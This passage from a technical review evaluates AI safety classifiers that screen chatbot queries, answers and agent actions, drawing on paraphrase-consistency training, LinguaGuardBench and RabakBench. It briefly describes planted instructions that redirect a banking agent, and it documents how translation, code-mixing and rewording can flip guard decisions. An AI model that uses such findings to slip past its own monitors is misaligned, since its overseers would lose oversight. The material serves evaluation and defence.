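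Training towards the mean gave the lowest any-flip rates in the ambiguous bin, 13.8% for the larger models and 3.2% for the smaller ones, but accuracy on a separate test fell by about one percentage point. Some of the guards no longer rated any answer confidently unsafe. Training towards the median did little better, and accuracy fell by a similar amount.

Pinneri and Louizos's own rule is "skew-aware". It converts each score to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and then measures how lopsided the set is. The measure is Bowley's skewness,

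(Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂)/(Q₃ − Q₁),

where Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the quartiles. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is a low value such as the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, it is a high value such as the 75th. For a balanced set, it is slightly below the middle, at the 40th. In the example above, the skewness is about +0.85, so the target is 0.30 and training pulls the two high scores down towards "unsafe".

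The rule therefore sets the target near the main cluster of scores. This works when the guard judges most paraphrases correctly, but otherwise it makes the guard worse. If a guard passes a harmful answer in eight wordings and catches it in two, the target will be high, and training will reverse the two correct decisions.

### Fewer flips, or different bins

Skew-aware training cut Llama Guard 3 8B's average any-flip rate from 44.5% to 24.7%, and its accuracy on BeaverTails, a test set of answers with human safety labels, rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Across the six models, the average any-flip rate fell by an average of 58%. Accuracy rose in five models and fell by 0.1 percentage points in the sixth, Granite Guardian 3.1 2B.

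The accuracy gain matters most because it is measured against human labels and rules out the collapse that the mean produced, but it is only about 1.6 points on average. ShieldGemma 2B's any-flip rate fell the most, from 35.0% to 6.5%, but its accuracy rose only from 48.0% to 49.1%. Giving every BeaverTails answer the more common of the two labels would have scored at least 50%.

The any-flip averages are much harder to interpret. Each is the unweighted mean of the three bins, so a bin that may hold a few dozen answers counts as much as one with over a thousand. The appendix also gives bin figures for the trained Llama Guard 3 8B that average 27.8%, not 24.7%. Worse, answers move between bins when their scores change, so the average can fall even if no decision changes.

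The paper's temperature scaling results demonstrate this. Temperature scaling is a standard correction for overconfident scores that divides the log-odds by a number T. When T is above 1, every score moves towards 0.5, but none crosses it. For example, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.61 at T = 5 and is still "safe". Temperature scaling therefore can't add or remove flips at a threshold of 0.5, as Pinneri and Louizos prove in the appendix. Yet it lowered Llama Guard 3 8B's average any-flip rate from 44.5% to 20.3%, further than the training did. At T = 5, only answers that originally scored at least 0.996 stay in the confidently safe bin. The others move to the ambiguous bin and lower its flip rate.

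A second breakdown in the appendix avoids the problem by splitting the answers at 0.5. By this measure, training reduced flips among answers first rated unsafe in all six models, from 59.1% to 50.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Among answers first rated safe, flips became more common in five of the six, rising from 0.54% to 1.59% for the same model. If the share of answers first rated unsafe was 2% both before and after training, that model's overall any-flip rate would have risen from about 1.7% to 2.6%. It would have fallen only if that share was more than about 10%.

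Training may also have made the guards stricter. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the flip rate among answers first rated unsafe fell from 79.49% to 36.78%. The simplest fractions that match these rates are 31 of 39 and 32 of 87. If those are the real counts, the guard rated more than twice as many answers unsafe after training, but about the same number flipped. Counting flips over the whole set before and after training would show whether they became less common overall.

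### Consistency and calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.80 are safe. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups items with similar scores and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size.

Pinneri and Louizos report that consistency training reduced this error by up to 40%, and they see a fundamental connection between the two properties. The largest reduction in their table is 35%, for Llama Guard 3 1B (from 0.283 to 0.185). The error fell by 8% and 12% for the two ShieldGemma versions. It rose for both Granite Guardian models, from 0.047 to 0.089 for the 2B version.

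A simpler explanation that fits all six results is that pulling scores towards a shared target makes a guard less confident. That helps an overconfident model and harms one whose confidence was about right. The best values of T support this. For Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, the best T was 0.96 before training, close to the 1.0 that means no correction. After training it was 0.57, so the model had become underconfident. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the best T fell from 5.0 to 3.2, so the model was still overconfident, but less so.

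Better calibration was also supposed to reduce flips, but that claim rests on the bin rates after temperature scaling, which changed no decisions. Temperature scaling still helps a service that uses the scores as probabilities, for example to decide which answers to send to a human reviewer.

### Pirates and lawyers

A guard could learn to ignore the way Qwen rephrases text without learning to ignore wording in general. To test for this, Pinneri and Louizos had the answers rewritten in four styles not used in training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. Each cell below gives the any-flip rate before and after training.

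| Model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
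| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains generalise, and 14 of the 18 bins did improve, including all of ShieldGemma's. The other four got worse, and three of those are confidently safe bins, which probably contain most of the answers. For both Llama Guard models and the larger Granite Guardian, the unfamiliar styles may well have caused more flips overall after training than before. The trained Granite Guardian 3.1 8B changed its decision on more than a quarter of the answers it had confidently rated safe.

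These styles, such as pirate speech, also poorly represent the ordinary variety in how the bank's customers write. A caricature can add menace or mockery that the original lacked, so some of the flips may be reasonable. Pinneri and Louizos call for a test on paraphrases written by people.

### Applying the repair to queries

A team that wants to train a query classifier this way does not need to guess the target, which is the weakest part of the method, because testers already know the correct decision for each seed prompt. The bank can train every paraphrase of the question about Maria Keller towards "block" and every paraphrase of the question about the Keller Road branch towards "allow". A classifier that blocked or allowed everything would then do badly on half of the training data. This requires only one label for each set of paraphrases.

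*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies a similar approach to the model that answers queries, training it to refuse a disguised harmful request as it refuses the plain version. The model is trained toward a response already known to be right rather than a compromise among several uncertain ones.

Punjabi uses paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt, without changing the classifier. This lowered the false positive rate to between 11% and 23%. But four of the five classifiers then caught only 10% to 14% of a set of harmful prompts. Those four flagged harmful prompts about as rarely as harmless ones, which makes them useless as filters at that setting.

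Newer guards may need less repair. IBM now offers Granite Guardian 4.1, according to its *Granite trust, safety and security*. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's October 2026 tests, rewording a request in English raised no general-purpose guard's flip rate by more than 1.4 percentage points over the placebo.

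## Translated requests with controls: LinguaGuardBench

The flips in *Guarding the Meaning* could be errors, corrections or noise. In October 2026, Demirkiran and Ernstberger of the company Kontext published LinguaGuardBench, a benchmark that uses labelled items and a placebo to tell these apart. It tests guards that check an agent's actions. It mainly concerns translation and uses English paraphrases as a control.

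### Translating one field

Before each tool call, such a guard reads the user's request, a log of the agent's actions so far and the action the agent proposes next, then allows or blocks that action. If a customer asks the bank's agent to summarise this month's payments, the guard should allow the agent to fetch the list of payments. If an instruction planted by an outsider in the data leads the agent to propose something the customer never asked for, the guard should block it.

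LinguaGuardBench takes its test steps from the banking, travel, office and Slack tasks in TS-Bench, which Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built from agent logs in *ToolSafe*. It has 1,220 labelled steps (868 safe and 352 unsafe) from 589 runs, but only 58 different user requests. The requests are harmless. A step counts as unsafe if it serves a planted task and changes something, for example by sending an email. Mou and colleagues left out steps that served a planted task without changing anything, because their effects were ambiguous, so the set lacks some of the hardest cases.

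Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated only the request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. A program checked that the log, the proposed action and the label stayed byte-for-byte identical. The label still applies after translation because it belongs to the action, which doesn't change. In a test that translates the text being judged, the translation may soften a threat or lose the word that made the text forbidden, so that the original label no longer fits. If a guard allows the agent to fetch the payments after an English request but blocks it after the same request in German, the German decision is wrong.

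The drawback is that the logs become slightly artificial. The agent still reasons in English and often repeats the English request. In about 60% of the steps, the log contains most of that request's content words. An agent with a Turkish customer might instead reason or search in Turkish. The guards were therefore tested on a mixture of languages as well as a translated request, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a fully Turkish session.

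### Controls for noise and wording

A translation also changes a request's length, its phrasing and how the software splits it into tokens. Besides the placebo rewrite, the study therefore includes six English rewordings: one with typos, one with different vocabulary, one terse, one polite and wordy, one casual, and one paraphrase that a person wrote before seeing any of the machine's versions.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran the hosted models three times each, nearly all at temperature 0. A model should always pick its most likely next token at this setting, but in practice hosted models still vary. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature 0. The verdict changed in at least one run for 10 of the pairs, and the average flip rate was 6.4%. The amount of variation also depends on the question. In *Jagged Judges*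 (2026), verdicts changed across ten identical runs in 8.0% of cases on one set of yes-or-no judgements about refusals, but in only 0.1% on a set about hedging. A tester therefore has to measure the variation on the actual test items.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how much the placebo matters. Its decisions changed on 12.4% to 14.9% of steps under the six English rewordings, but they also changed on 12.7% under the placebo. Subtracting the placebo's flip rate gives the placebo-adjusted flip rate, which averages only 0.6 percentage points.

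The subtraction slightly understates the effect of wording, because a noise flip can undo a wording flip. If wording flips a decision with probability w and noise independently flips it with probability n, the final decision differs from the original when exactly one of the two happens:

observed flip rate = w(1 − n) + n(1 − w) = w + n − 2wn.

Subtracting n leaves w(1 − 2n). For gpt-oss-120b, n is 12.7%, so the adjusted rate is about three quarters of w, and its 0.6 points would correspond to a w of 0.8 points. For most of the other guards, n is below 5% and the correction is negligible.

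Demirkiran and Ernstberger also pre-registered the study, recording their hypotheses and main measure before testing any guard on a rewritten request. This prevents researchers from trying many comparisons and presenting the most striking one as the original question. The pre-registered runs covered ten guards and three languages (German, French and Turkish). The main measure was the placebo-adjusted flip rate for the English rewordings, and the plan also included the hypothesis that translation affects decisions.

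Demirkiran and Ernstberger later added Swahili, Amharic and nine of the guards: six small general-purpose models and three models built to judge agents. They finalized the new translations before running any guard on them, so they couldn't have adjusted the texts to get a result. But several of the most striking findings depend on languages and guards they chose after the first runs.

### Checking the translations

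Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the translations and four of the six English rewordings. Two LLM judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each rewrite with the original request. Claude translated the translations back into English before comparing them. Across the nine pre-registered conditions other than the placebo, Claude accepted 521 of 522 rewrites and Gemini accepted 516. A person then read all of the rewrites and the placebos and made one correction, to a Turkish translation that had dropped a possessive.

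The team reads German and Turkish but not Swahili or Amharic, so for those two languages they relied on the judges and on back-translation. Both judges accepted 57 of the 58 Swahili requests. For Amharic, Claude accepted 51 and Gemini 55, and the team repaired four. Three of those had weakened a superlative, such as "highly rated" for "highest-rated", and the fourth had changed "both lunch and dinner" to "lunch or dinner". These errors would change what the agent should do. The remaining Amharic requests may still read awkwardly, and a guard may react partly to clumsy translation.

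### Results by language and model size

The table covers 18 of the 19 guards. It leaves out a control that runs Gemini 3.8 Flash without the user's request. The middle column gives raw flips under the placebo, and the last two give placebo-adjusted flip rates in percentage points. An asterisk marks a translation figure that covers only German, French and Turkish. B stands for billions of parameters.

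| Guard | Safe steps blocked, English (%) | Unsafe steps caught, English (%) | Placebo flips (%) | English rewordings | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2 | 98.8 | 1.7 | +0.6 | +0.9* |
| GLM 5.2 | 31.3 | 99.7 | 6.1 | −0.1 | +0.3* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.9 | 97.6 | 12.7 | +0.6 | not completed |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.3 | 90.9 | 2.8 | +1.0 | +2.0* |
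| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8 | 97.7 | 4.2 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 34.2 | 100.0 | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.9* |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3 | 100.0 | 1.0 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 26.2 | 86.4 | 1.6 | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2 | 54.0 | 1.2 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 37.1 | 98.9 | 0.5 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 29.8 | 77.3 | 3.8 | +1.4 | +3.9 |
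| Gemma 4 E2B | 3.9 | 12.8 | 0.4 | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 7.1 | 89.2 | 4.5 | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 43.8 | 91.8 | 1.6 | +3.5 | +7.7 |
| Safiron 8B | 18.3 | 41.2 | 0.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 67.2 | 100.0 | 2.4 | +1.8 | +4.3 |

The last four rows list guards that their developers trained specifically to judge agents. Gemma 4 E2B blocked so few requests of any kind that Demirkiran and Ernstberger leave it out of their averages.

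For the nine remaining guards below 13 billion parameters, the average adjusted flip rate was 1.5 points on French, 2.1 on German, 3.1 on Turkish, 4.2 on Swahili and 4.4 on Amharic. This order roughly follows the amount of language data available for training models. ShieldAgent, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and AgentDoG account for about 60% of the Amharic average, but the median also rises, from 1.2 points on French to 3.5 on Amharic. Amharic is the only one of the five not written in the Latin alphabet, so its result could reflect the script as well as the scarcity of training data.

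Only one of these nine guards, TS-Guard, was in the pre-registered runs, so the full trend needs replication. Results for the pre-registered languages were consistent with it, though, with Turkish harder than German or French.

The direction of the errors differed with model size, and mid-sized open models tended to block more of the safe steps when requests were not in English. Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 33.8% of safe steps after English requests, and its rate was 4.7 percentage points higher after German requests and 5.0 points higher after Amharic ones. Gemma 4 26B's rate was 2.9 points higher after Turkish requests than after English ones. No guard with 12 billion parameters or more had a statistically significant loss of recall in any language.

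All the significant losses of recall were in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 54.0% of the unsafe steps after English requests. Its recall fell by 3.1 to 4.5 percentage points in four of the languages and by 7.4 points in Amharic, which is about 26 more misses among the 352 unsafe steps. Qwen 3.5 9B lost 3.1 points on Swahili, and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B lost 2.0 points on German.

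Size may not be why the three general-purpose models lost recall. They had caught between 54% and 86% of the unsafe steps in English, while Qwen 3.5 4B, which is as small as any of them, caught 98.9% and did not lose recall in any language. AgentDoG 4B did not lose recall either, though it blocked two thirds of the safe steps as well as all the unsafe ones. A guard that already misses many unsafe steps probably scores others just above its blocking threshold, so a small change in the input can turn a block into a pass. Recall in English may therefore predict this failure better than parameter count does. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call the size pattern a tendency and give TS-Guard as an exception, since it has 7.6 billion parameters but the share of safe steps it blocked rose by 3.6 percentage points after German requests.

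Many of these shifts are small next to the errors the same guards make in English. Translation barely changes GLM 5.2's decisions, but the model blocks 30% to 31% of permitted steps in English, German, French and Turkish. Nemotron Nano 9B misses nearly half the unsafe steps in English. Of the three models the study classes as frontier models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 combine stable decisions with low error rates. In the languages each was tested in, Gemini's adjusted flip rate is 0.0 points and Claude's is at most 1.1.

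The purpose-built guards did surprisingly badly. ShieldAgent changed its decision on 12.1% of steps when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% under the placebo. The guards' documented training data and prompts are in English, which could explain the result. But ShieldAgent's flips were partly improvements, since its false positive rate fell by 3.8 to 7.6 points after translation. False positive rates are also harder to interpret for ShieldAgent, Safiron and AgentDoG, because these guards judge the whole record up to the proposed action, while the labels describe only the action. A step scored as a false positive may therefore be a correct reaction to something earlier. This doesn't affect their flip rates, which compare each guard with itself.

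Of the 77 combinations of guard and language, 39 showed a significant change in at least one of the two error rates. If translation had no effect and the tests worked as intended, about seven or eight would show one by chance. The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow because the resampling treats runs that share a request as independent. This is unlikely to explain all of the excess over chance.

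### A few long requests

Most of the translation flips come from a small number of requests. When requests were translated into Turkish, TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its decisions, or about 113. One request, for the highest-rated hotel in Paris with instructions for handling ties, covers 26 steps, or 2% of the total. TS-Guard blocked 12% of these steps when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish. This request accounts for 21 of the roughly 113 flips.

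Gemma 4 26B is a more extreme case. On one Turkish request that lists several tasks to perform in order, it went from blocking 62% of the 69 steps to blocking 97%, a net change of about 24 steps. It changed only about 30 decisions in Turkish overall, so its average Turkish flip rate mostly reflects its reaction to that one request. A benchmark with 58 different requests could have given a much lower rate.

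Translation also lowered some block rates. For example, TS-Guard's block rate on one of the multi-task requests fell from 92% to 33% when the request was in Swahili.

A bank whose customers type short questions may see almost none of these extra blocks, but one that lets customers request several tasks in one message may see many. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recommend specifically testing long instructions that have been translated. The second bank could start with "Show me this month's payments, find the largest, and email me a summary", which its policy permits, and check every step in each language it serves. The study did not test any fixes. Translating requests into English before screening, or setting a different threshold for each language, might reduce the extra blocks, but both need testing.

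The blocking threshold also affects which guards look stable. Guards using the shared prompt give a harm score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and in the main results a request is blocked at 0.5 or above. When the researchers blocked only at 1, Nemotron 3.5 30B's adjusted flip rate under translation rose from 2.2 to 5.7 points, while Nemotron Nano 9B's fell from 1.8 to 0.7. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed within 0.2 points of zero at that threshold.

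### The guard that did not need the request

The nineteenth guard was Gemini 3.8 Flash with the user's request removed. It made the same decision as the normal version on all 3,660 pairs (1,220 steps, three runs each), so its recall was still 97.7% and its false positive rate 1.2%, the best combination in the study.

Deleting the request changed none of the strongest guard's decisions on these steps, so translating it could hardly have affected them. The paper describes this guard as not reading the request, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. The same model might use the request when the rest of the log does not settle the answer.

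The result is a serious criticism of the benchmark, because it can't test whether guards understand a request, in any language, when they can decide without it. In principle, a guard needs the request to judge whether an action is what the user wanted. Sending €500 to a builder is fine if the customer asked for it, but theft if the instruction came from a planted message. In these logs, however, the agent's reasoning usually indicates what the user wanted, so a capable guard can decide from that alone. Only 3 of the 1,220 steps have the request copied word for word in the history, so the guard was not just reading the original text there.

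A better test set would pair identical logs with different requests, so that the same payment is right for one request and wrong for the other, without the agent's reasoning revealing which is which. A guard that couldn't see the request would then misjudge one case in each pair. Gemini's zero flips on LinguaGuardBench are weak evidence of how it would do on that test in Amharic.

Translating the request changed the decisions of weaker guards. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had expected the most flips on steps where the log does not repeat the request, because there the guard would have to rely on the translated text. This was true of AgentDoG, whose adjusted flip rate was 7.2 points on those steps and 2.4 on the rest, and of Nemotron 3.5 30B (2.8 against 1.8). Claude Sonnet 5 and TS-Guard had higher rates on steps where the log repeated the request. TS-Guard's rate was 4.1 points on those steps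 and 2.4 on the rest.

LinguaGuardBench proposes that some guards treat a foreign-language request as suspicious in itself, while others react to the mismatch between a Turkish request and an agent that restates it in English. The second explanation is plausible, but it came after the results were known, and steps that repeat the request also tend to come later in a run, which might explain the effect instead. Translating the agent's reasoning as well would test the mismatch explanation. If the flips disappeared, much of the effect would come from the artificial logs, and guards might do better with real Turkish users than these figures suggest.

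### Comparing the two paraphrase results

The English rewordings had little effect. Averaged over all six rewordings, no general-purpose guard's flip rate exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 points. Individual rewordings sometimes had a larger effect. For example, the polite version added 2.3 points for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B. Every guard that was noticeably affected was affected more by translation. By contrast, *Guarding the Meaning* reports that between 36% and 75% of confidently unsafe answers flipped under paraphrase.

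The gap is partly due to the Qualcomm figures being any-flip rates, which rise with the number of paraphrases. If each rewording had an independent 1.4% chance of changing a decision, ten rewordings would produce at least one change for about 13% of items, and 50 would do so for about half.

A larger part of the difference comes from which items the percentages cover. The Qualcomm rates above 35% apply to answers the guards first rated unsafe or ambiguous, which were probably a small minority. Among confidently safe answers, the any-flip rate was at most 0.8%, which is lower than many single-rewording rates in LinguaGuardBench. Averaged over all answers, the older guards may have been about as stable as the newer ones.

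The studies do seem to differ on items that a guard first blocks. LinguaGuardBench doesn't report an any-flip rate for these items, but its other figures set an upper limit for some guards. Gemma 4 12B blocked about 615 steps after the original English requests, and its flips under all six rewordings add up to about 102. Even if each flip fell on a different step that it had first blocked, its any-flip rate among blocked steps would be 17%. The same calculation for Qwen 3.8 27B gives 7%. Both are well below the lowest Qualcomm figure of 36%, though that study may have used more than six paraphrases per answer. For noisier guards such as Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, the limit is too high to be informative.

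Noise could have inflated the Qualcomm rates, since the study did not subtract a placebo rate, but it probably explains only a modest share of them. Noise mostly affects scores near the threshold, and these answers scored 0.25 or less. The very low rates among confidently safe answers also suggest that the guards were fairly steady away from the threshold.

Which text the researchers reworded seems more important. Pinneri and Louizos changed the text that the guard had to judge, whereas LinguaGuardBench changes the request and leaves the judged action alone. Gemini made identical decisions without the request, which shows how little the reworded part can matter. Even a false alarm should be stable in LinguaGuardBench, because whatever in the log triggered it is still there after the request is reworded. By contrast, if an odd phrase in an answer triggers a false alarm, paraphrasing the answer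 may remove the phrase.

The two tasks also require different abilities. In Mou and colleagues' tests on the same agent steps, Llama Guard 3 8B, one of the guards in the Qualcomm study, caught only 22% of the unsafe ones, and Qwen3Guard 8B caught under 2%. Both are designed to classify text by its content, and an unsafe step often looks like an ordinary email or bank transfer. A good result on one task therefore doesn't imply a good result on the other. The bank's query classifier receives only the query, so the Qualcomm study is the closer comparison, even though it tested answers.

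Newer models may handle paraphrases better, but the evidence for this is weak. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examined whether paraphrasing questions changes how well language models answer them. When an LLM judge scored the answers, the accuracy of two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, varied little across paraphrases, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.0 percentage points. The study attributes much of the sensitivity in earlier work to rigid scoring methods, such as matching the exact wording of an answer, rather than to a fault that newer models have fixed. But stable accuracy doesn't rule out frequent changes in individual answers, because equal numbers can go from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The study also tested models that answer questions, not guards.

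In LinguaGuardBench, the purpose-built guards averaged 2.0 points under English rewording, and the five small general-purpose models averaged 0.8. Some of the purpose-built guards use older base models (TS-Guard and ShieldAgent are built on Qwen 2.5), but they also differ in training and prompts, so the age of the base model is only one possible reason for the difference.

No guard appears in both studies, so we can't separate the effect of newer models from that of a different task. Running the newer guards on the Qualcomm paraphrases, with a placebo and human labels, would separate the two effects. This should be affordable, since Demirkiran and Ernstberger spent about $1,460 on computing for their entire study, a third of it on machines that sat idle during an outage.

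## Mixed-language text: Singapore's RabakBench and LionGuard 2

LinguaGuardBench translated whole requests, but many bilingual people mix languages within one message. A bank customer in Singapore might ask for Maria Keller's home address, as in the bank's original seed prompt, by typing "Eh, Maria Keller stay where ah? Can check for me?" This is Singlish, Singapore's everyday variety of English, which also borrows words from Malay, Tamil, and Chinese languages such as Hokkien. Nearly all the words in this query are English, but "stay" means "live", the question word comes late, as it does in Chinese, and the particle "ah" marks a question.

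*Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) uses "code-switching" for a change of language between sentences and "code-mixing" for a change within a sentence, though it notes that many people use the words interchangeably. The difference matters for classifiers. In the code-switched prompt "I lost my card. ¿Qué domicilio tienen registrado de Maria Keller?", each sentence is ordinary English or ordinary Spanish. In the code-mixed prompt "¿Me dices the home address que tienen on file for Maria Keller?", neither language supplies a complete sentence, so if a classifier was trained on each language separately, its training data may contain nothing similar.

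People also write one language in the script of another. A Hindi speaker with an English keyboard might use Latin letters to ask for the same address, typing "Maria Keller ke ghar ka pata kya hai?" These spellings vary between writers, and the software may split them into unfamiliar tokens, much as it does with typos.

### How RabakBench was built

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced RabakBench, a test set named after a Singaporean word for "extreme". They work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The set has 1,341 Singlish texts, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, for a total of 5,364 texts.

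Some of the Singlish texts are comments from local web forums, including some that the team used templates to turn into chatbot queries. Language models wrote the rest to provoke errors from five existing classifiers, and a person removed anything that made no sense or didn't sound local. Four of those five classifiers also appear in the results (Llama Guard 3 and the services from Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI), so their scores are probably lower than they would be on a random sample of Singlish.

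The labels cover six categories: hateful content, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and "all other misconduct". Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 texts, and the team then looked for language models that could replace a human labeller. They left out one person at a time and counted how often a model agreed with the other five at least as well as that person had. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did best of the six candidates, and a majority vote among these three set the labels for the whole collection. Each model's agreement with the human consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.68 and 0.72, which is respectable for a subjective task. However, 50 texts include few examples of the rarer categories, and a majority vote can't correct an error that two of the models share.

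The labelling instructions are also stricter than many services would want. For example, they count swearing about a long queue as misconduct, so a guard that lets the complaint through is marked as missing an "unsafe" text. The instructions also conflict with the paper, in which Chua and colleagues criticise guards for reading a Singlish expression of frustration that mentions jumping onto the railway track as a serious sign of self-harm. The instructions give a sentence with the same expression as an example of suicidal thoughts, so a guard that flagged it would probably be marked correct.

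Language professionals in Singapore agreed on 20 example translations per language over three rounds of review. GPT-4o mini then translated all the Singlish texts using these examples, and each translation kept the label of its original. Bilingual raters scored a sample of 200 machine translations from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.09 for Malay, 3.83 for Chinese and 2.49 for Tamil. The professionals' own Tamil examples scored only 3.30, partly because the Hokkien and Malay words in Singlish often have no Tamil equivalent. Malay and Tamil had only two raters each, so one strict rater could have lowered the Tamil average considerably.

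Back-translation had ranked the Tamil translations highest, although human judges rated them the worst of the three languages. When GPT-4o mini translated its own output back into Singlish, a program that compares meanings scored the match with the original at 80.5 out of 100 for Tamil, 80.1 for Malay and 77.1 for Chinese. A model can apparently reverse its own mistranslations, so a tester who relied on back-translation would have accepted the Tamil translations.

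Only the Singlish part of RabakBench tests mixed language as people use it. The other parts are mainly tests of translated text.

### Scores by language

The table gives F1 scores. The rows for Azure, Google, OpenAI and LionGuard 2 come from *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Singapore team's own classifier. Two tables in that paper give the Chinese and Malay scores in opposite orders, so the table below uses the order that agrees with RabakBench's results. The last row gives calculated scores for a hypothetical classifier that flags every text.

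| Classifier | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 67.0 | 66.2 | 48.7 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
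| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| Flags everything | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

The last row is high because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.766, so its F1 is 2 × 0.766/(1 + 0.766), or about 86.7%. Only LionGuard 2 scores higher, by about a point in Singlish and Chinese. A high F1 on RabakBench is therefore weak evidence that a guard can recognise harmless Singlish.

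The low scores are more informative, because F1 limits the share of unsafe texts a classifier can have caught (its recall). If F is the F1 score as a fraction, recall is between F/(2 − F), when the classifier flags no safe texts, and 1.31 times that, when it flags all of them. WildGuard's recall was therefore between 65% and 85% in Singlish but only 1.2% to 1.5% in Tamil. Its developers trained it on English, and it apparently treated nearly all Tamil text as safe. A service that used it for Tamil speakers would have almost no screening. AWS had near-zero scores because it didn't support Chinese or Tamil.

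Comparing classifiers with each other is harder because they apply different policies. Chua and colleagues matched each guard's categories to their own as well as they could. Llama Guard 3 has a category for defamation but none for ordinary insults, so its F1 of 1.3 on Singlish insults mostly reflects a difference in policy, not a failure to understand Singlish. The test setup also helped the two best open models. The team gave gpt-oss-safeguard RabakBench's own policy as its instructions, and counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, which raises recall on a set where most texts are unsafe.

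The paper also overstates its precision. Its 95% confidence intervals are about 0.2 points wide, but with 1,341 texts they should extend roughly 2 to 3 points on either side of the score. The 0.6-point difference between the average scores of Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard is therefore too small to show which model is better.

Language mixing may not be the reason Singlish was hard. Llama Guard 4 did worse in Singlish than in Malay or Tamil, but WildGuard and AWS did best in Singlish, presumably because most of its words are English. To isolate the effect of mixing, a tester would need a plain English version of each text, which RabakBench doesn't include.

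### LionGuard 2

LionGuard 2 is much smaller than a guard model. An existing OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the text's meaning. A small network with 0.85 million parameters then uses the embedding to score the text on the six categories and classify it overall as safe or unsafe. The team can retrain this network in under two minutes without a graphics processor. The Singapore government uses LionGuard 2 in its internal services, where it can screen both queries and answers.

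LionGuard 2's training data consists of 26,207 texts: 20,333 comments from local forums, 2,098 comments that GPT-4o mini rewrote as chatbot queries, and 3,776 texts from public English datasets. It contains no separate Chinese, Malay or Tamil texts. Words from these languages appear only where Singlish speakers used them, so LionGuard 2 depends on the OpenAI embeddings to transfer what it learns to other languages.

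The classifier had an average F1 of 80.3% when trained on the local comments alone, 45.3% when trained on the public English data alone, and 81.5% when trained on both. This is good evidence for collecting local text, although the test sets are also mostly local.

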